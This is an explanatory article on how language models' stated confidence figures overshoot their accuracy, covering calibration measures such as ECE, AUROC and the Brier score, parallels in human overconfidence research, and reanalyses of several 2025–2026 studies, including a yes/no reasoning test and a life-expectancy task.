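# Overconfidence in language models' stated confidence, and how it changes after errors

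## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer a question and also state how likely the answer is to be right, for example "90%". This figure is the model's stated confidence. A user who cannot check an answer has little else to go on, and software that acts on a model's output without a human reading it may use the figure to decide whether to act, ask or stop. The figure is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the model is right.

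Language models' stated confidence is usually too high. In one 2025 experiment with reasoning questions, it exceeded their accuracy by roughly 20 to 60 percentage points. In another, some chatbots rated their performance higher after a task than before it, even when they had done badly. Overconfidence is easy to confuse with failing to notice a particular mistake or repeating one after someone has pointed it out, but a model can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right is not overconfident, but its stated confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

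The companies that build language models publish little about calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include one.

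### How a model comes to write "90%"

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. When a model is asked to give a probability along with its answer, it generates both this way, and no separate mechanism supplies the number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a typical prompt from earlier work, which asks only for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. The model replies with each on its own line.

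A token probability is a different quantity. It is the probability that the model's own output layer gives to the text of the answer. For an answer of several tokens, the probabilities multiply:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Multiplying token probabilities gives tiny values for long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. If an answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6, but the model may still write "95%" beside the answer. The stated number has its own token probability, perhaps 0.7 for "95" and 0.2 for "90". *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models to state more accurate confidence by adjusting the probabilities of these numbers. Its training penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its real chance of being right.

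Token probabilities measure how expected a piece of wording is given the text before it, so they are not necessarily a more reliable measure of confidence than what a model states. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models to four sets of questions fixed and measured the token probability of each answer after different preceding text. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer, although the answers, and therefore the number of correct ones, were the same.

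*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models, reports another problem with token probabilities. Once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer should be C, the token "C" is close to certain in the final line, however shaky the reasoning was. The paper also found that models, like people, tend to state their confidence in round figures. On one of its tests, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities it examined were round in this way.

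Models also signal doubt by hedging or refusing to answer. Users see only the model's text, not its token probabilities. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence figures are badly calibrated, or the reverse, so a result about one signal does not carry over to another.

### The measures, with a worked example

All the usual measures require the stated confidence for each answer and whether that answer was right. For example, a model might answer ten questions. It states 95% confidence on five of them and gets four right, and states 85% on the other five and gets two right.

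**Overconfidence** is the simplest measure:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − accuracy

The model's mean confidence is 90% and its accuracy is six out of ten, or 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A negative difference would mean it was underconfident.

**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In the example, the 95% answers are right 80% of the time and the 85% answers only 40% of the time. Researchers often plot calibration as a curve, with stated confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

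**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, boils the curve down to one number. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps by bin size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

In this example, ECE is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.85| = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30. This equals the overconfidence only because confidence is too high in both bins. When confidence is too high in some bins and too low in others, the errors offset each other in the overconfidence score but not in ECE. ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify this choice.

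**Discrimination** is how well higher confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level. The usual score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name left over from signal detection. It has a plain meaning:

AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one) + ½ × P(the two are tied)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 12 pairs (four right answers at 95% against three wrong ones at 85%), the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count half, so the score is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

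So this model ranks its answers fairly well but is still far too sure of them. Its 95% answers are more likely to be right than its 85% answers, but more than half of the 85% answers are wrong. The **confidence gradient** is the change in accuracy that goes with a one-point change in stated confidence. The two groups differ by 10 points in confidence and 40 points in accuracy, so the gradient is 4. A perfectly calibrated model would have a gradient of 1.

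The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with the outcome set at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = mean of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence scores 0.9025, a right one scores 0.0025, and the ten answers average 0.31. The model would have done better by stating 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

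The score also mixes calibration with discrimination. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research on people, splits the score into parts using a method from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The method starts with a term that depends only on overall accuracy (0.24 in the example), adds a penalty for miscalibration (0.1125), and subtracts a credit for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy (0.04). The result is 0.3125, the score above before rounding.

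The measures pull apart most clearly when the ten answers stay the same and only the stated figures change.

| Figures stated for the two groups | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 65% and 55% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Subtracting 30 points from every confidence figure removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. A paper that reports only AUROC therefore cannot show overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about the case in the row with 60% throughout, where a constant figure equal to overall accuracy earns a perfect ECE but doesn't help the user judge any single answer. A paper that reports only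 ECE can therefore make useless confidence figures look good.

### Points, totals and timing

Percent and percentage points are easy to confuse here because confidence and accuracy are both percentages. A model with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy is overconfident by 30 percentage points, but its confidence is 50 percent higher than its accuracy. Papers don't always distinguish the two. Michael and colleagues, for example, write of "9% overconfidence" for models that averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, meaning nine percentage points.

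Confidence in single answers also differs from an estimate of a total score. The ten figures in the worked example add up to nine expected right answers, but only six answers were right. If asked to estimate its total, the same model could answer "seven" and would then look only slightly overconfident. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of judgement in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In one study, 502 people predicted American football games, gave each prediction a probability from 50% to 100%, and then estimated how many of their predictions would come true.

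A group's average estimate can be close to its actual score even when individual estimates are not. The participants got 60.6% of games right and had estimated 58.7%, so as a group they underestimated themselves by about two points. Individually, they missed by 15.7 points on average, some too high and some too low. Cash and colleagues call this individual miss "calibration error", which is different from ECE.

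Confidence estimates also differ in when they are made. An in-advance estimate comes before the attempt, and an after-the-fact estimate comes after it, though normally before anyone has marked the answers. The football estimates were after-the-fact because the predictions were finished, even though no game had started. After an attempt, a person can also use their feeling of how it went. A language model can use the reasoning and answer it has written, whereas before the attempt it has only the question. *CALIBER* (2026) builds on this difference by training models to state confidence at both points. The later estimate is not necessarily more accurate, because the extra information may include a page of fluent but wrong reasoning.

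### Overconfidence in people

Psychologists studied these questions in people for decades before anyone tested machines. In the standard task, a person chooses between two answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and states the probability that the choice is correct, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people were overconfident in most tasks. Weather forecasters, who give probabilities with their forecasts every working day, were a notable exception.

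The size of the error depends on how hard the questions are. Across sixteen experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence on harder questions, but by far too little. In this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, people are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 paper, overconfidence changed to underconfidence at about 75% correct.

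The weakest participants on the hardest questions were right 34% of the time, worse than a coin toss, with an average confidence of 68%. These extreme figures need caution because they come partly from selecting people and questions with poor results. To check whether this selection affected the findings, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave separate hard and easy tests to new groups. The calibration curves were essentially the same.

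The cause of the effect is more contentious. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They attribute this to random error. Suppose a person's underlying judgement is sound, but the confidence they report varies randomly around it. Some of the answers reported at 95% were pushed up to that figure by error, so fewer than 95% of them are right and the person looks overconfident. If we instead take the questions the person gets right 95% of the time, the reports can err further down than up, because they can't exceed 100%. The average report is therefore below 95%, and the same person looks underconfident.

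Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, pressed the point further. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any bad luck in the choice of questions that lowers measured accuracy raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. The ends of the scale matter as well. On a scale that starts at 50%, someone who gets half the questions right can come out overconfident or exactly right, never underconfident. When Juslin and colleagues corrected for these two problems across the published studies with two-choice questions, the hard-easy effect almost vanished. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, concluded from a mathematical derivation that all types of judges will show it in almost all circumstances. Not everyone accepted the statistical reading, and a critique of Erev and colleagues appeared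 in 2000 under the title *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?*

A hard-easy effect alone is weak evidence that a language model has a human-like flaw, since nearly any noisy judge would produce one. But noise lowers confidence on easy questions, so it cannot explain why a model is far too confident on both easy and hard ones.

Moore and Healy (2008) argued in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that the word "overconfidence" covers three things. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student who got three of ten questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to others, as when a student believes his score was the best in the class but half the class beat him. Overprecision is being too certain of what one believes. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a value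 such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

Moore and Healy explain part of the pattern with a simple model in which a person has a prior expectation of the score and an uncertain impression of how the test went, and blends the two:

expected score = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × impression

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α is one half and people expect a score of five out of ten beforehand, someone who scored two will guess 3.5 on average, and someone who scored nine will guess seven. Low scorers therefore overestimate their scores and high scorers underestimate theirs, even though the model doesn't assume that anyone is vain. People know even less about others' scores than about their own, so their guesses about others stay closer to the prior expectation. After a hard test, they overestimate their own scores but overestimate others'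 scores even more, so they believe they did worse than everyone else.

Experiments that collect one probability per answer cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right counts as both. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests of language models. Such experiments also do not measure overplacement.

The best-known claim about overconfidence in people is the Dunning-Kruger effect, which writers on AI sometimes apply to chatbots. In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" of making errors and being unable to see them, because judging how well one has done a task takes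 the same skill as doing it well. In support, they found that teaching participants the skill helped them recognise their limits.

In Kruger and Dunning's study, almost everyone guessed that they were somewhat above average, which is a bad guess for weak performers and a decent one for strong performers. Scientific American reports that the top scorers put themselves at the 68th percentile, only six points above the bottom group's guess. This finding is narrower than the popular version, in which the least able people think they are the best.

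McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the dual-burden idea directly. They had 151 people solve visual logic puzzles, and measured skill on one set and confidence on another so that luck on one set would not affect both measures. Poor performers were less confident than good ones, as they should have been. How efficiently people used the information they had to rate their confidence was unrelated to how well they performed. Poor performers still overestimated themselves the most, but this pattern was driven overwhelmingly by the performance scores themselves. Comparisons of weak and strong language models can mislead in the same way. If all the models state about 90% confidence, the weakest will show the most overconfidence because overconfidence is stated confidence minus accuracy, whether or not that model is any worse at telling its right answers from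 its wrong ones.

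## The reasoning-question experiment behind the 20 to 60 percent figure

The figure of 20 to 60 percentage points comes from *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave five language models 10,000 yes/no questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also gave 2,000 of the questions to people, and in a second experiment they looked at how seeing a model's answers changes people's own.

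Three of the models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, came from OpenAI. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are small open models from Meta. All five date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so the exact percentages can't be applied to current models.

### Questions derived from facts by logic

Most earlier calibration studies used standard question sets, which were probably in the models' training data. When a model reproduces an answer it has seen before, its confidence reveals little about how it would handle a new problem. To get new questions, Sun and colleagues used a method that Li, Li and colleagues (2024) had developed in *Drowzee* to catch language models' factual errors.

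The method starts from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Kyoto", "located in" and "Japan". A program in Prolog, a language for logical deduction, then derives new facts using five rules:

- Negation: if a statement is true, its opposite is false.
- Symmetry: if A is different from B, then B is different from A.
- Inversion: if A is the parent of B, then B is the child of A.
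- Transitivity: if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C.
- Composition: several of these steps in a chain.

For example, Wikidata might place the novelist Haruki Murakami in Kyoto, and Kyoto in Japan. The transitivity rule then gives the new fact that Murakami is in Japan. GPT-4o turned each derived fact into a question starting with "Is it true that", so this one would become "Is it true that Haruki Murakami is located in Japan?" The right answer follows from the logic, so nobody has to look it up. The researchers checked the relations by hand and kept 476 after removing ambiguous ones.

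The 10,000 questions cover ten subject areas, including religion, health and mathematics, with 1,000 questions each. They also divide evenly into five types: composite, inverse, negation, transitive and temporal. Symmetry is not a separate type because the method uses it mainly within composite questions. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) describes a later version of Drowzee that includes temporal questions, such as whether an event took place within a given period after a certain year.

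This design makes memorised answers less likely but does not rule them out. The underlying facts come from sources that models train on, and many web pages must mention, for example, that Murakami is Japanese. The questions test knowledge as well as reasoning. When Li and colleagues sorted the errors in their own tests, about half came from faulty inference and about 40% from wrong facts.

### Similar confidence, different accuracy

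All the models got the same prompt, with instructions to think step by step, answer yes or no, and pick the likelier answer even if unsure. The model then had to explain its reasoning and list the facts it had used. Only then did it give separate probabilities that its answer, its facts and its reasoning were correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
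| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |

The paper's summary rounds the two extremes to "between 20% and 60%", but these are differences in percentage points. GPT-4o's overconfidence is 30 points rather than 31 because of rounding.

Four of the five models stated an average confidence of 94% or 95%, but their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. o1 was right twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet their stated confidence was about the same. Most of the difference in overconfidence between models therefore comes from differences in accuracy. The exception is Llama 3.1, which was as accurate as GPT-4o but less overconfident because it stated lower confidence.

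The results were stable when Sun and colleagues ran all 10,000 questions five more times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in a new random order each time. GPT-3.5 scored 35% in every round with an average confidence of 94%, and GPT-4o scored between 63% and 65%. GPT-3.5 was either right all six times or wrong all six times on 88% of the questions, and GPT-4o on 92%. This consistency is partly due to the temperature setting of 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token at each step. The reruns show that the errors were not random slips, but they don't test whether different questions or a different prompt would give the same result.

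If an answer needs both its facts and its reasoning to be right, and errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other, the chance of a right answer is the chance that the facts are right multiplied by the chance that the reasoning is right. GPT-3.5's average confidence was 96% in the facts and 91% in the reasoning, and the products averaged 87%, seven points below its stated confidence in the answers. When the products replaced the stated confidence in the answers, overconfidence fell for every model, to 52 points for GPT-3.5, 24 for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, 17 for o1 and 16 for Llama 3.1.

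Sun and colleagues see this gap as a sign of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of things to be more likely than its parts allow. But a yes/no answer can be right by luck even when a fact or a step is wrong, so confidence in the answer can reasonably be somewhat above the product. Either way, most of the overconfidence remains after the correction.

### How people did on the same questions

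For the human comparison, the researchers picked 2,000 questions and checked by hand that each was unambiguous, so that wrong answers would come from gaps in knowledge or reasoning rather than confusing wording. In January 2025 they recruited participants through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant answered ten questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each one. Participants were right 66% of the time and their average confidence was 70%, so they were overconfident by 4 percentage points.

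Unlike the models, people had money at stake. For one question chosen at random, a computer drew a number X between 0 and 1. If X was below the participant's stated confidence c, the participant won a prize if the answer was right. Otherwise, the participant won the prize with probability X. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, then:

chance of winning = p × c + (1 − c²) / 2

The chance of winning is highest when c equals p, so the best strategy is to state the real chance. But a small error reduces it very little, by (p − c)² / 2. Someone with a real chance of 66% who states 70% lowers their chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Stating 94%, as the models typically did, would lower it by about four points.

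Payment schemes like this can also distort answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), whose work Sun and colleagues cite for their scheme, found that telling people about the incentives under a similar rule made their reports less truthful and pulled them towards the middle of the scale. In the Prolific study, nearly 35% of human answers had a stated confidence of exactly 50%. Some of these people may have been more confident than they reported, so the true human average may be above 70%, but it would have to be about 20 points above that to match the models.

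The choice of participants matters less. The main analysis covers 545 of the 588 people who finished, leaving out those who stated confidence below 50% on half or more of their questions. Confidence below 50% makes little sense with only two options, because someone who thinks "yes" has a 30% chance of being right should answer "no". With everyone included, accuracy is about 65% and confidence about 67%, so the measured overconfidence is even smaller.

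The models' results on these 2,000 questions give the fairest comparison with people. GPT-4o's accuracy rises from 63% on the full set to 68% on these questions, and its overconfidence falls to 26 points. For o1, accuracy rises from 73% to 81%, and overconfidence falls to 15 points. The other three models' results barely change. On these questions, o1 was much more accurate than people, but its overconfidence was almost four times theirs.

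The hand-picked questions may be easier for the stronger models. Alternatively, some questions in the full set may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer on file, so that a strong model loses marks unfairly. Such flaws would inflate measured overconfidence, as Juslin and colleagues pointed out about studies of people. The 15 points from the checked questions are therefore probably a better estimate of o1's overconfidence than the 22 from the full set.

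### The confidence gradient

An average cannot show whether a model's lower figures are more trustworthy than its higher ones. To find out, Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model:

accuracy = a + g × (c − 1)

Here c is stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, a is the accuracy when the model states 100%, and g is the confidence gradient. For GPT-4o on the full set of questions, the line is roughly:

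accuracy = 0.80 + 2.57 × (c − 1)

For people, a is 0.81 and g is 0.52. The two start from nearly the same point but move in opposite directions as confidence falls.

| Stated confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: overconfidence | People: accuracy | People: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20 points | 81% | 19 points |
| 95% | 67% | 28 points | 78% | 17 points |
| 90% | 54% | 36 points | 76% | 14 points |

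GPT-4o's answers with 90% stated confidence were correct only slightly more than half the time. People's overconfidence shrank as they became less sure, and eventually turned into underconfidence. When they said 50%, they were right 54% of the time.

If the gradient is 1, overconfidence is the same at every level of stated confidence. If the gradient is above 1, overconfidence grows as stated confidence falls, and if it is below 1, overconfidence shrinks. On the full set, the gradient was 2.77 for o1, 1.46 for Llama 3.1, 1.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.67 for Llama 3.2.

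These lines hold only for the range of confidence levels that the models use. GPT-4o's line drops below 50% accuracy at a stated confidence of about 88% and reaches zero at about 69%. A real model would not be wrong every time it stated 69% confidence, so the line is not useful at low confidence levels.

### A Dunning-Kruger effect or a narrow band of numbers?

Sun and colleagues interpret the steep gradient as a stark case of the Dunning-Kruger effect. They suggest that a model uses the same training data to pick the best-fitting answer and to estimate whether that answer is right, so it can't detect what the data left out. A person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question may realise that she knows little about Roman history. Sun and colleagues argue that a model gets no such warning, and that the problem gets worse as the answers become less certain.

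A simpler explanation is that the models state their confidence within a narrow range of high numbers. Suppose a model gets 60% of harder questions and 80% of easier ones right. It distinguishes the two kinds perfectly, but gives 90% confidence for the harder questions and 95% for the easier ones. Accuracy changes by 20 points while confidence changes by 5, so the gradient is 4. The model is overconfident, especially on the harder questions, even though it ranks the two kinds correctly.

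Random error has the opposite effect. A hypothetical person faces the same two kinds of question, also tells them apart perfectly, and has no bias, but reports figures that are off by 10 points, up or down at random. The harder questions get 50% or 70%, and the easier ones get 70% or 90%. Answers given at 50% are right 60% of the time, those at 70% are right 70% of the time, and those at 90% are right 80% of the time. The gradient is 0.5, almost the same as for people on Prolific, and this person also looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. Erev and colleagues described the same effect in studies of people.

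So two judges can know their own limits equally well even if one has a gradient well above 1 and the other has a gradient of 0.5. The published results allow a rough test of whether this happened here. The standard deviation of confidence, which measures its spread around the average, was 20.3 points for people and 5.6 for GPT-4o. If we stretch each model's confidence ratings until they spread as widely as people's, its answers stay in the same order, so its discrimination doesn't change, but its gradient shrinks in proportion to the stretch. The table uses the 2,000 questions that people also answered.

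| | Confidence gradient | Standard deviation of confidence | Gradient after stretching to people's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.52 | 20.3 points | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.49 | 4.3 points | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 5.6 points | 0.7 |
| o1 | 2.61 | 4.8 points | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.55 | 11.3 points | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.42 | 7.5 points | 0.2 |

After stretching, every gradient is below 1, and the gradients for GPT-4o and o1 are close to the human gradient. Most of the difference between models and people therefore comes from how widely they spread their confidence levels.

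Confidence also predicted correct answers at least as well for the three most accurate models as it did for people. It accounted for 11% of the variation in correctness for Llama 3.1, 9% for GPT-4o, 8% for o1 and 5% for people. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the human data combine hundreds of individuals who use the scale differently. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that these models have much less sense of what they don't know than people do.

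Other studies found the same pattern with different questions. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three sets of questions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common figures made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B varied less with task difficulty than people's does.

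The gradient is also an odd measure of the Dunning-Kruger effect. A model whose confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy would have a gradient of zero, and so would show no effect by this measure. Llama 3.2 is close to this case, since its confidence explains less than 1% of the variation in its correctness, and it has the lowest gradient of the five models. GPT-4o and o1, which have the highest gradients, are among the best at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger in larger models, the reverse of Kruger and Dunning's proposal that the least skilled people have the poorest insight.

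The term "Dunning-Kruger effect" usually implies a comparison between weak and strong performers. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compared six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models consistently overestimated themselves, while the stronger ones were better calibrated or even underconfident. The five models in Sun and colleagues' first table also fit this pattern, with GPT-3.5 the most overconfident and o1 the least. But most of those five state about 94% confidence, so their results are not evidence that the weaker models are worse at judging their own accuracy.

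The narrow band explains the gradient but not the overconfidence. Spreading the numbers over a wider range does not lower their average, and the experiment does not show why the band sits around 94% instead of 65%. The experiment also does not test the proposed mechanism, that models cannot detect gaps in their training data. Testing that would require questions sorted by whether the model has learned the underlying facts.

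### Why GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss

GPT-3.5's score of 35% is strange for a yes/no test. Random guessing on 10,000 questions would almost always score within about a point of 50%, so something other than ignorance must have pushed GPT-3.5 towards the wrong answer. Reversing all its answers would have given a score of 65%, which is better than GPT-4o's. Sun and colleagues do not explain the result.

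A likely cause is a habit of answering "no" on a test where most of the right answers are "yes". The method derives true facts and asks whether they are true, so the right answer is normally "yes" except on negation questions. Suppose that "no" is right for the 2,000 negation questions and "yes" for the other 8,000. A model that says "no" three-quarters of the time, whatever the question, would then score:

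0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

The real split is uncertain because Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the right answers are "yes", and the right answer to a temporal question could be "yes" or "no". If about 80% of the right answers are "yes", answering "yes" to every question would score higher than any model did on the full set. Part of the difference in accuracy between the models could then reflect how readily they say "yes".

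There is some evidence that models lean towards "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this bias when models lacked the relevant knowledge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made it worse, and offering "I don't know" as an option reduced it. Sun and colleagues' prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not allow "I don't know". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) took English questions with neutral A and B options and reworded them as yes/no questions, which increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in all five models tested. The five included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B but not GPT-3.5, and earlier research on GPT-3 and Llama 2 had found no clear pattern.

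GPT-3.5 also did better when it could decline to answer. It gave false answers in 42% of cases in Li and colleagues' tests, where the prompt allowed "I don't know" and the scoring accepted that reply. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, it was wrong 65% of the time. The questions and scoring differed, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. But a model that says "no" when it would otherwise have said "I don't know" makes an error whenever the right answer is "yes".

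GPT-3.5 was still badly overconfident, since it stated 94% confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. But if it had guessed at random with the same confidence, its overconfidence would have been 44 points instead of 59. The other 15 points come from scoring below chance, which may reflect how it handles yes/no questions more than how it judges its own answers. Without GPT-3.5, overconfidence ranges from 22 to 33 points on the full set of questions and from 15 to 33 points on the ones the researchers checked by hand.

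## Tests that vary difficulty, and how newer models score

Sun and colleagues used one kind of question, so their figures cannot show how overconfidence changes with difficulty. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, from easy to very hard. They classed five as reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and six as chat models, including GPT-4o. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance.

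Overall, the models' stated confidence (88%) was nine points higher than their accuracy (79%), but the gap varied widely between question sets. The table shows results averaged across the eleven models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
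| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles with five options | 59% | 84% | 25 points |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | 7 points |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is right | 52% | 69% | 17 points |

The models were underconfident on the reading questions but overconfident by 25 points on the logic puzzles. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on how the question sets are weighted. Weighting them by number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, which are both lower than the published averages but have the same nine-point gap. Weighting the six sets equally gives a seven-point gap.

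Difficulty also depends on which model is answering. Four of the eleven models solved more than 95% of the logic puzzles, and the other seven solved fewer than half. o3 got 97% right with an average stated confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. GPT-4o's average confidence was similar, at 86%, but it got 36% right, so it was overconfident by 50 points.

HaluEval is slightly different because it tests whether models notice errors more than whether they are overconfident in their own answers. The researchers showed each model an answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked only how likely the answer was to be right. About half the answers were deliberately false, so a calibrated model's confidence would average about 52%. o3 averaged 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, which means it accepted nearly every false answer.

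### LifeEval: one task at different levels of difficulty

The question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, and some are more likely than others to be in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to change the difficulty and keep the task the same. It works in four steps:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25.
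2. The model guesses the age at which the person will die.
3. The model states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.
4. The researchers work out the real probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

If q is the chance that someone who reaches a given age dies at that age, then for a person who has reached age a:

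P(dies at age i) = (1 − q at age a) × … × (1 − q at age i − 1) × (q at age i)

Adding this up over all the ages within range of the guess gives the chance that the guess is close enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that q is 30% at age 100, 35% at 101 and 40% at 102. Someone who has reached 100 has a 30% chance of dying at 100, 24.5% at 101 (0.70 × 35%) and 18.2% at 102 (0.70 × 0.65 × 40%). A guess of 101 therefore has a 72.7% chance of being within a year of the truth, so a calibrated model would state about 73%.

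The score uses real probabilities instead of individual deaths, which avoids the problem of unlucky cases that Juslin and colleagues found in studies of people. The life tables also determine how hard each question is, regardless of what the models answer. The best possible guesses would be close enough 56.8% of the time on average, and every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, came within four percentage points of that. The differences in overconfidence between models therefore come almost entirely from the confidence they state, unlike in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

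At the hardest level, where the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their real chance of being right was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. At the easiest level, where it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. The real chance rose by 82 points between the two levels, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

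Michael and colleagues attribute this hard-easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Errors that are as often too high as too low would mostly cancel out in an average over many questions of the same difficulty, so noise would have to produce the effect in another way, and Moore and Healy's formula offers one. If the models blended a prior expectation of about 66% with the real chance, and gave the expectation a weight (α) of 0.44, they would produce exactly these two averages. Two results are too few to test a formula with two adjustable numbers, but the calculation shows how close to the middle the models' stated confidence stayed.

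### Reasoning models and chat models on LifeEval

The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their guesses were about as accurate, with 54% counted as close enough compared with 53% for the chat models, but the reasoning models stated 54% confidence on average and the chat models 67%.

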